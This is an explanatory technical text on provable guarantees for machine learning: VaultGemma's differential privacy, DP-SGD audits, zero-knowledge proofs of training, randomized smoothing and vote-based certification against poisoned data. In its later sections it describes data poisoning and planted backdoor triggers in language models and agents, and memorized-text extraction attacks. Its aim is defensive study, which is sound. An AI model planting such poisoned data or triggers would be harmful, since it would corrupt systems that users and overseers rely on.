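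The researchers tested this with a network that works out the day of the week from a date. They trained it on the years 1900 to 2099, so the inputs representing other centuries were never active. On dates from those centuries, its accuracy was 6.7 to 15.4 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for guessing. When they instead gave it the century as a single number, which was never zero in training, accuracy fell to 0.6 to 2.9 per cent.

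A second part of the theorem covers missing information of this kind and applies to any learner, not only to gradient descent. Suppose two functions agree on all the training inputs, but their slopes differ by Δr beyond some point k. The learner gets the same examples in both cases, so it gives the same answers. For an input x beyond k, its expected error is at least ½·|Δr|·(x − k) for one of them. For example, if two tax schedules agree up to an income of $600,000 and differ by 5 percentage points above it, the taxes at $1 million differ by $20,000. A learner that has seen only incomes up to $500,000 will have an expected error of at least $10,000 at that income under one of the schedules.

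The other theorem concerns checksums such as the Luhn rule for payment-card numbers, which doubles every second digit, adds the two digits of any result above 9, and accepts the number if the sum of all the resulting values is a multiple of 10. If the digits are random and even one is hidden, the chance that the number is valid is exactly 1 in 10, whatever the others are, so there is no partial pattern for a network to learn first and refine later.

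Changing which positions the rule doubles gives a family of checksums. For two members that differ in d positions but share at least one, the average product of their outputs, after subtracting the mean from each, is 0.05 × 0.2^d. With d = 8, this is about 0.0000001, compared with 0.09 for a checksum multiplied by itself. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever checksum produced the labels, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that its variation across checksums shrinks exponentially as the numbers get longer.

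In their experiments, networks trained on 10.2 million card numbers scored 49.3 to 51.0 per cent on a test where guessing scores 50. The same network can do the task, because a language model wrote weights for it that the researchers proved correct for every 16-digit number. The theorem doesn't strictly imply that training would fail here, since it concerns a family of checksums and not the Luhn rule alone. The researchers had also conjectured that training could not learn to check Sudoku grids, but withdrew this when better-tuned training reached 100 per cent.

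The Luhn rule has a very short description, so a model that implemented it compactly would have an excellent generalization bound. But the theorem does not show whether training will find such a model.

### Could a theory of training supply more?

A generalization bound takes the training loss and the length of the model's description as given. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain why trained models contain so little information. A theory of training would have to explain this, and it might also predict which of several equally good models training will return.

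One such theory studies networks whose layers are infinitely wide. In the best-understood version, the neural tangent kernel limit, each weight moves so little during training that the output is effectively a linear function of the weights. A formula then gives the trained network's output for any input. This formula is more informative than a generalization bound because it applies to individual inputs, including those outside the training distribution. But the limit omits the new internal features that practical networks develop during training. Other infinite-width limits include them, but their equations are much harder to solve. Proving anything about a particular network would also require a bound on how much it differs from the infinite one.

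Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, concerns a Bayesian learner, which averages over all possible weights according to how well they fit the data. When the number of training examples n is large, the learner's expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible by about λ/n. Here λ reflects how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the allowed excess loss decreases. In textbook statistical models, λ is half the number of weights. In neural networks it can be much smaller, because many changes to the weights leave the function the same. λ therefore gives a precise sense in which a huge network can be simple. However, gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, and researchers can only estimate λ for large models.

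Some recent work measures the training process directly. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) adds up a network's loss on each example before training on it, then subtracts the final loss. On two image data sets, the result correlated above 0.9 with the actual generalization gap. The accompanying bound covers only a fixed, finite test set, and the method has not yet been tried on transformers. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) provides formally sound bounds for the narrower task of training a classification layer on top of a language model, in this case to detect hate speech.

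The result about the two tax schedules holds for every learner, so no theory of training can overcome it. But a theory could predict what a network will do where the data don't determine the right answer. For example, the predictions of ReLU networks tend to continue in straight lines beyond the training range. An engineer who knew this could foresee that a network trained on incomes up to $500,000 would miss a higher tax rate that starts above that. In the experiments of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the tax networks predicted too little tax above $500,000.

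## VaultGemma: a guarantee that comes from the training algorithm

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, along with a theorem that bounds how much any one piece of training text could have influenced the model. The theorem is about the training algorithm, so proving it didn't require measuring the model's loss, compressing the model or working out how it does its task.

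The property is differential privacy. It matters for language models because they sometimes repeat training text word for word, including names and phone numbers.

### The definition

A training algorithm M takes a data set and returns a model. Because it uses random numbers, each data set leads to a probability distribution over possible models. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

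Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For example, S could be the set of all models that complete "Maria's phone number is" correctly. If ε is small, e^ε is close to 1, so training is almost as likely to produce such a model without Maria's record as with it. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so a record cannot make a result much less likely either.

The term δ allows for rare failures. An algorithm that published each record with probability δ and otherwise ignored the data would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, McMahan and colleagues therefore prefer a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

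The definition limits how reliably an attacker who inspects a model can tell whether a certain record was in the training data. If the attacker wrongly guesses "yes" in 1 per cent of cases where the record was absent, they can correctly guess "yes" in at most e^ε per cent, plus δ, of cases where it was present.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

Abadi and colleagues introduced the standard method for deep networks, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Each step goes as follows:

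1. Choose a batch by including each record independently with probability q.
2. Calculate the gradient g of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights as usual.

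A single odd record could have a gradient of any length, so clipping ensures that each record moves the sum by at most C, and the noise partly hides that change.

To see how much one step reveals, suppose that the attacker knows all the other records and subtracts their gradients. Along the direction of the remaining record's gradient, the attacker then sees a number o from a bell curve with standard deviation σC. Its mean is 0 if the record was absent and at most C if it was present. In the worst case, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

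o/(σ²C) − 1/(2σ²).

Researchers call this the privacy loss. It has no upper limit, because o can be arbitrarily large, and δ covers the rare large values. When the record is present, the loss averages 1/(2σ²).

The losses from all the steps add up. With σ = 4, the average loss is 1/32 per step, so a record used in all 10,000 steps would have a total loss of about 312, which would leave it unprotected. Random batches reduce the loss because, with q = 0.01, the record is used in only about 100 steps. An attacker who knew which 100 could still learn a lot, since ε would be about 13 for δ = 10⁻⁵. Because the attacker doesn't know, ε is only about 1.26, as Abadi and colleagues calculated using the moments accountant, a method that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss. The best earlier general theorem gave 9.34 for the same run.

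### Why the finished weights do not matter to the proof

Abadi and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of training in the ordinary way and adding noise to the finished weights, because nobody has a useful limit on how much one record can change the weights of a deep network. Noise large enough to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

The proof for DP-SGD avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker sees the noisy sum from every step. Anyone who has those sums and the random starting weights can calculate the finished weights, so the finished weights cannot reveal anything more.

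This argument uses a general rule called closure under post-processing. Let f be any procedure that doesn't use the private data again. Then f(M(D)) is in a set S exactly when M(D) is in the set of models that f maps into S. The definition already covers that set of models, so f(M(D)) satisfies the same inequality with the same ε and δ.

Quantization and fine-tuning on new data are both such procedures, so neither can weaken the guarantee for the original data. A property proved about particular weights, by contrast, may fail when the weights change. The new data are protected only if the fine-tuning is also private. If someone fine-tunes the model on any of the original records, the rule no longer applies to those records.

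Some developers apply DP-SGD only when fine-tuning a model pretrained without it. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), warns that this can create a false sense of security, since the model may already have memorised personal information.

The proof doesn't depend on the architecture or on whether the model learns anything. Nobody can verify the property from the weights alone, because a non-private training run could have produced the same weights.

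### How Google trained VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles that it had used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. It packed the tokens into sequences of 1,024 and treated each sequence as one record. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's own chips, with σ = 0.614 and an average of 517,989 sequences per step. The resulting guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

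The batches are this large because the noise stays the same size no matter how many gradients it is added to. With a billion weights, the noise in one step has a length of about 0.614 × √10⁹ × C, or 19,000C. A thousand clipped gradients cannot add up to more than 1,000C, but half a million can exceed the noise if enough of them point the same way. In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) therefore recommend a much smaller model and much larger batches than for ordinary training.

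The value of δ guarantees less than it appears to. The training data consist of roughly 13 billion sequences, so the definition with this δ would permit an algorithm that published one or two of them outright. DP-SGD doesn't do this, because its protection weakens gradually as the noise takes rarer values, but that follows from the details of the algorithm and not from ε and δ alone.

Privacy cost the model a good deal of ability. The scores below are percentages.

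| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and McKenna compare VaultGemma to ordinary models from about five years earlier. On HellaSwag, where guessing scores 25, it scores well below even GPT-2, released in 2019. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 probably comes from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older design and training recipe rather than from privacy.

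Google also tested for memorisation. It took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. It found no matches, even when it allowed differences of up to 10 per cent. Every ordinary Gemma model showed some memorisation on the same test.

### One sequence or ten

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so the probability of any behaviour is at most 7.4 times what it would be without a given training sequence, plus δ. Ignoring δ, an attacker who gave a sequence a 50 per cent chance of being in the data could become at most 88 per cent sure that it was. This is far from perfect secrecy, but a factor of 7.4 hardly matters for something the model would almost never guess. The chance of guessing a random ten-digit phone number is one in ten billion. If the number was in only one training sequence, the chance that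 the model gives it in reply to a given question is still below one in a billion.

The protection fades if the number is in several sequences. Removing k sequences one at a time means applying the inequality k times, which multiplies ε by k and raises δ to

δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

For the phone number, this gives the following limits:

| Sequences with the number | ε | δ | Highest possible chance of giving it |
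|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00002 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | 1 in 18 |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 | no limit |

For ten sequences, e^ε is about 485 million. These are worst cases, and a more specific analysis of DP-SGD could give lower limits. But seven copies is realistic, because Google's sampling could include the same document in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy as a separate record. A long document also spans several sequences. Web text rarely makes clear which data belong to which user, but where this is clear, Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that it would be better to protect all of a user's data together.

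VaultGemma does reproduce some repeated text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested it on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. It completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8 per cent. The researchers could not check how often these passages occur in Google's data, but the result is compatible with the theorem. It also suggests that Google's test found nothing partly because most randomly chosen passages occur only once.

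Diwan and colleagues also asked for contact details of people with common first names, and 2 of 200 answers contained real people's details. This doesn't show a breach either, since those details may appear on many web pages.

A limit on the influence of each record also doesn't make a model truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that when a private model has failed to learn a rare fact, it tends to make something up rather than leave the fact out. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles that included new ones about AI, then had it write articles on the same AI topics. Without privacy, 37.7 per cent of its claims were correct. With ε = 16, 33.8 per cent were correct, a difference that could be chance, and with ε = 8, 31.6 per cent were, no better than before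 fine-tuning. VaultGemma also got fewer facts right than ordinary Gemma models.

What an auditor learns from the theorem is therefore a comparison: the model behaves much as it might have if any one sequence had been missing. The behaviour itself could be good or bad. (The same comparison limits what an attacker can achieve by planting a single sequence, though other methods give more direct guarantees against poisoned data.)

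### Did the program match the proof?

The theorem applies to VaultGemma only if Google's program correctly implemented the algorithm in the proof. Small programming errors can invalidate the guarantee without visibly affecting the model, except perhaps by improving its performance.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) caught such an error. A variant of DP-SGD called backpropagation clipping had apparently trained a classifier of handwritten digits to 98.9 per cent accuracy with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, about 30 times better than the state of the art. The researchers ran the published code 100,000 times on the standard 60,000 images and another 100,000 times with one mislabelled image added. They guessed that a model had seen the extra image whenever its loss on that image was below 2.64.

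They guessed "yes" for 4,922 of the models that had seen the image and for 174 of those that had not. Even after a generous allowance for chance, the first rate is more than 16 times the second, so ε must be above 2.79. With the claimed ε, the ratio could hardly exceed 1.23.

The cause was that the program averaged the loss over the batch, which divided each record's gradient by the batch size, 4,096, before clipping. The programmers had assumed that the division came after clipping, so they made the noise 4,096 times too small. They accepted the finding and corrected the code. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar errors.

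An audit like this can refute a claimed ε but never confirm it, because a better attack might still succeed. Auditors also often need access to data and to intermediate stages of training, as Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues note in *Confidential-DPproof* (2024). Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim about the digit classifier, but training VaultGemma 1,000 times is impractical. Newer audits need only one training run, in which the auditor guesses which of many known test records were in the data. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines the limits of these audits, including evidence that for some algorithms the ε they detect stays below the true one. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes a "privacy debugger" that lets programmers look inside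 the software, because tests that check only inputs and outputs work poorly on long chains of components.

A more widespread discrepancy is in how batches are formed. The proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record joins each batch independently with probability q. The resulting batches vary in size, which is inefficient on the hardware, so most programs shuffle the data and cut them into equal batches. Abadi and colleagues did this in 2016 and disclosed it. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes how many later developers also shuffled but reported the guarantee for Poisson sampling.

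In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed that this can be badly wrong. For one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling. The factor e^ε rises from about 7 to about 60,000.

Shuffling can protect a record less well than Poisson sampling because equal-sized batches can reveal which batch the record is in. Suppose each batch holds 100 records and every record except the target contributes −1 to the sum. Before noise is added, every batch without the target sums to −100, so the batch with the target stands out. With Poisson sampling, batch sizes vary anyway, so a different sum reveals less about where the target is. For large enough values of ε, shuffling needs a smaller δ than Poisson sampling does, but at the settings developers report, shuffling can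 be much worse.

In a second paper, *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024), Chua, Kumar and colleagues found that the gap remains over several passes through the data, and they developed a way to do Poisson sampling at scale. Google first loaded VaultGemma's data in uniform batches, then switched to this method, which draws a batch of random size and pads or trims it to a fixed size. The padding took up less than 2 per cent of each batch. Many other large projects still shuffle their data, according to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026).

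### Proving that the training took place

Outsiders have to trust Google's account of what its program did. A dishonest company could leave out the noise to get a better model, and querying the model would not necessarily expose this. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that for any private training algorithm there is another whose models look the same to anyone who queries them without a secret key, but reveal the training data to anyone who has it. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Evidence about privacy therefore has to come from the training run.

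A zero-knowledge proof can supply it. This is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else, such as the weights. The trainer first publishes commitments to the data and the weights, which fix their values without revealing them, so the trainer cannot change them later. The trainer then proves that running the declared algorithm on the committed data produces the committed weights.

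Checking such a proof takes far less work than repeating the calculation. An important tool is the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the trainer states that g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1) = 11, where g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy.

1. The trainer sends the formula for g(x,0) + g(x,1), which is 7x + 2. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 2 and 9, and the auditor checks that they add up to 11. The auditor then picks a random x, say 5, where the formula gives 37.
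2. The trainer sends the formula for g(5,y), which is 15y + 11. Its values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 26, which add up to 37 as they should. The auditor picks a random y, say 4, where the formula gives 71.
3. The auditor calculates g(5,4) = 1 + 10 + 60 = 71, and accepts.

A trainer who falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to send a wrong formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the trainer would avoid detection only if the auditor picked that point, or a similar one in the next step. Real systems pick from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, so this is very unlikely. Checking a sum over n variables takes only n rounds, even though the sum has 2ⁿ terms. Matrix multiplications consist of such sums, and the trainer uses the commitment to prove the value needed for the last check. For functions such as ReLU, the trainer proves that each pair of input and output appears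 in a public table.

Constructing the proof is the slow part. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves every step of gradient descent and combines the proofs into one, whose size doesn't depend on how long the training lasts. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, with batches of 16 images. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years, and VaultGemma has 100 times as many weights and uses batches 32,000 times as large.

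An auditor can use Kaizen's proof to verify where the weights came from. If the data contain harmful examples, the proof shows only that the model was correctly trained on them. It also doesn't establish privacy unless the declared algorithm is private and the random numbers are generated honestly, because a trainer who can choose the noise could set it to zero.

Shamsabadi and colleagues deal with this in their system, Confidential-DPproof, by including the noise and the random choice of batches in the proof. In an experiment on the CIFAR-10 photographs, they certified ε = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for a classifier with 91 per cent accuracy. The certification took about 100 hours, although the private training covered only a single layer with 41,000 weights, on top of features calculated beforehand. Such a certificate would have ruled out the wrong noise in the digit classifier and the mismatch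 over shuffling. *VeriDP* describes a later system that proves the clipping, averaging and noise for each step separately, so that a trainer cannot tamper with the stages in between.

Others have tried to reduce how much training the proof must cover. Liao, Wang and colleagues (*zkLoRA*, 2025) prove steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which adjusts only small added matrices, for models with up to 13 billion weights. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, 2025) look for an alternative to proving the whole run, which takes more work with every training step.

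### Proving a test score

In October 2026 Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, proposed leaving the training out altogether. Despite the name, which stands for a proof of training, the system proves how a finished model scores on a test:

1. The auditor chooses a way of scoring, such as the loss on the next token, and the trainer commits to the weights.
2. The auditor then chooses the test sequences.
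3. The trainer runs the model on them and proves, in zero knowledge, that the committed weights get the stated score.

The order matters because a trainer who knew the test in advance could train the model to pass it. One run of the model is also far cheaper to prove than thousands of training steps:

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | training on committed data | 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step |
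| Confidential-DPproof | private training | 41,000 weights | 100 hours |
| zkLLMPoT | score on a 512-token sequence | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | score on a 512-token sequence | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

The auditor can check a zkLLMPoT proof in less than half a second. The trainer also has to commit to the weights once, which takes about half an hour for 13 billion weights. However, Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, and added up the times rather than timing a complete proof for a real model.

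An auditor who picks the sequences at random gets a held-out test of a model that the trainer can no longer change. As in the chapter on learning theory, 10,000 right-or-wrong questions would estimate the error rate to within 1.5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. At 131 seconds per sequence, proving the answers one after another would take 15 days. The certified score is for a copy of the model whose weights have been rounded to whole numbers, and the proof doesn't show that the company's customers get answers from that copy. To show that, the company would have to attach a proof to each answer. Other systems can produce such proofs.

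A trainer can get a good score on the chosen sequences with a model that behaves badly on others, and Liang and colleagues warn that a certificate "should not be read as a broader guarantee about a model's safety". The system also cannot replace a proof of private training. An auditor can use it to test whether the model's loss on a particular passage is unusually low, which would suggest memorisation. But an ordinary loss on every passage tested would not establish any value of ε, because ε depends on what the training algorithm would have done with other data.

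## Smoothing and partitioned training: guarantees by majority vote

VaultGemma's training adds noise to gradients, which limits how much any one record can change the model. By similar mathematics, adding noise to a model's input limits how much a small change to that input can change the answer. Randomized smoothing does this by running a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returning the most common answer. Partitioned training defends against attackers who tamper with the training data. It trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their answers by vote. In both cases the proof is about the voting rule, which people wrote, so it holds whatever the weights are.

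### A vote over noisy copies

Let f be any classifier and x an input, such as an image. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in x. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to the noisy input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[f(x + noise) = c].

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if this class has probability p, and p is above ½, then g gives the same answer for every input closer to x than

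R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, because 99 per cent of the area under the standard bell curve lies to the left of 2.326. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

To see why, suppose the classes are "cat" and "dog", and picture the noisy copies as a cloud around x, with f labeling a share p of the cloud "cat". An attacker who moves x also moves the cloud, and "cat" loses the vote if f labels less than half of the moved cloud "cat". We know nothing about f except p, so we have to assume the worst case, in which the move puts as much of the cloud as possible in the "dog" region. The density of the moved cloud relative to the original increases in the direction of the move. The worst possible f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with "cat" on the near side and "dog" beyond it.

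Along any direction, the cloud follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A flat boundary with a share p of the cloud on its near side is therefore σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and "cat" keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches that boundary. In the example, after a move of length 1, at least Φ(2.326 − 1/0.5), or 63 per cent, of the cloud is still "cat". Classifiers with flat boundaries exist, so p alone can't justify a larger radius.

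This is the two-class form. With more classes, it groups all the other classes into one. If the runner-up's probability is known to be at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel by 255 brightness levels or a thousand pixels by 8. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical 224 × 224 image, alters each value by less than one level. The noise is much larger, with a typical length of 194.

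### What smoothing costs

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. Their program used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit for p. If the network assigns 99,100 of the new copies to the guessed class, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9 per cent confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, a risk that sound bound propagation doesn't have. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 are assigned to the guessed class, the lower limit for p is 0.99993, so the program can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ.

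The results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were the best of their time:

| σ | Correct without an attack | Radius | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. An answer without a certificate needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could cause more abstentions, even within the certified radius, by pushing the vote towards a tie.

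Although the theorem covers every f, it gives no useful radius for a classifier that fails on noisy images, as most ordinary ones do. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided this training by placing a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The two models together are another f, so the theorem applies unchanged. Using models that others had already trained, they certified 71 per cent accuracy at radius 0.5, 14 points above the previous best.

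Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the diffusion model misestimates the noise and so produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They trained the classifier on the worst of these images and report a new record for certified accuracy on ImageNet. The guarantee still lowers accuracy. The classifier in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), a related method, correctly classifies 88.6 per cent of ImageNet images when it runs without noise.

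The number of runs is also still a problem: tight bounds take 10,000 to 100,000 per input, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). Their alternative treats part of the network as linear near the input, estimates how noise would affect its scores, and samples from the resulting distribution. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices. But the confidence limit then applies to the approximation, not the network, so the certificate depends on how good the approximation is.

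Smoothing illustrates the claim in the title of *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025). A slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person but can be far outside the certified radius. The theorem also covers only the vote, so a company that certifies the voting classifier g but runs the base classifier f once per image to save time has no guarantee.

### One bad example, one vote

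Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used voting to protect against poisoned training data:

1. Split the training data into k parts that don't overlap.
2. Train one model on each part, without using the other parts.
3. Run all k models on each new input and return the answer with the most votes.

If an attacker adds an example, it ends up in one part and affects one model. At worst, the attacker gains complete control of that model, which has only one vote.

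The argument depends on how the program splits the data, so Levine and Feizi choose each example's part from the example's own content. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. If the program instead split the file by position, with the first thousand examples in part 1, the next thousand in part 2, and so on, an attacker who inserted one example at the top would push an example across every boundary and could change all the models. Levine and Feizi also sort each part and fix the random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.

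Suppose there are 250 models, of which 150 vote "stop sign", 60 vote "speed limit" and 40 vote for other signs. The most efficient attack turns "stop sign" votes into "speed limit" votes, and each changed vote narrows the gap of 90 by two. After 44 changes the vote is 106 to 104, and after 45 it is tied at 105. The answer survives 45 bad examples, or 44 if the rule for ties favours "speed limit". In general, the number of bad examples the answer survives is half the gap, rounded down, after subtracting one from the gap if the runner-up would win a tie.

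This counts examples that the attacker adds or removes. Altering an example is equivalent to removing the old version and adding a new one, possibly in another part, so the answer survives only about 22 altered examples.

The guarantee doesn't require clean training data. If the 250 models were trained on data with up to 44 planted examples, the answer is provably the same as it would have been without them. Differential privacy also limits the influence of a record, but it only bounds the ratio by which probabilities can change, and that bound weakens with each additional record.

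*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that such votes also protect against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a trigger. An operator can count the votes on the input, including any trigger in it. If the winning answer leads by enough votes, the planted training examples can't have decided it. The theorem doesn't rule out the trigger fooling models trained on clean data.

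### The accuracy lost

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, so it is less accurate than a model trained on all of it. Voting recovers part of the lost accuracy. The last column of Levine and Feizi's results below gives the largest number of training examples that can be added or removed with at least half of the test images still provably classified correctly.

| Data | Parts | Images per part | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Bad examples tolerated |
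|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | – |

With k models the tolerance can't exceed k/2, so a strong guarantee needs many parts. But on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training gets well over 90 per cent right, splitting the training set into 250 parts instead of 50 lowered both the tolerance and the accuracy. The individual models became so inaccurate that their votes were scattered across classes. Even the best setting tolerates only nine bad images among 50,000.

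The results are much better if the attacker can change labels but not images. All the models can then learn from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels have to be split. With the labels split into 1,000 parts, the vote got 89 per cent of CIFAR-10 images right and tolerated 392 wrong labels.

Other defences may not do much better against general attacks. The lethal dose conjecture holds that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get an input right, then no method with N examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. Splitting the data into parts of about n examples gives about N/n models accurate enough to vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) concludes that, if the conjecture is true, voting over parts is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn from as few examples as any method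 can.

### Language models

Partitioned training would badly weaken large language models, because they need enormous amounts of text. With 500 parts, each model would learn from only 0.2 per cent of the text, and the developer would have to run all 500 models for every answer. The guarantee would still cover fewer than 250 bad examples, however large the data set. VaultGemma's training data contained about 13 billion sequences, and an attacker who can publish web pages could easily add more than 250 bad ones.

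Free text is also a poor fit for voting. Two models may give the same advice in different words, and a vote on whole answers would count them as disagreeing. If the models vote on one token at a time, a change to an early token alters the context for all later tokens.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, deal with this by having every model continue from the text the vote has chosen so far. Each token has its own tolerance for bad examples, and the smallest tolerance applies to the whole passage. With fewer bad examples than that, no token changes, so the context for the next token doesn't change either.

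They also certify that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 100 models choose an action for a software agent: 60 vote "search", 30 vote "read" and 10 vote "delete". An attacker can replace "search" with "read" by changing about 15 votes, but has to change about 25 to make "delete" win. This kind of guarantee ignores harmless changes of wording, so it can tolerate more bad examples.

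In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software agents calling tools into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a language model with a billion weights on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to tamper with at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. The copies' majority vote was for the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning.

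Running the models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. When the researchers fine-tuned only the last three layers, so that the models could share the computation of the earlier layers, answers came about six times faster. But accuracy fell to 54 per cent and the median tolerance to 163. In either case, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so anything planted in its training text would affect all of them.

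The guarantees were weaker for conversation. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences between chatbot answers into 20 parts and trained three different language models this way. With one bad example in the training data, their best voting rule guaranteed that an average of about the first eight tokens of an answer would stay the same. With nine bad examples, it guaranteed about one token. They also tested real attacks that poisoned 10 per cent of the data, far more than any of these certificates covers. In the case where the attack worked best on a single model, voting cut its success rate from 48.9 to 5.7 per cent. This is useful evidence about those attacks, but a different attack might do better.

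Ghitu and Wicker also describe three certificates for narrower tasks. Pei and colleagues (2023) use partitioning and voting to protect text classifiers against trigger words. He and colleagues (2025) apply smoothing to randomised text. Xiang and colleagues (2024) defend models that look up documents before answering, without extra training. The model answers from each document separately and the system combines the results, which limits the influence of a few corrupted documents.

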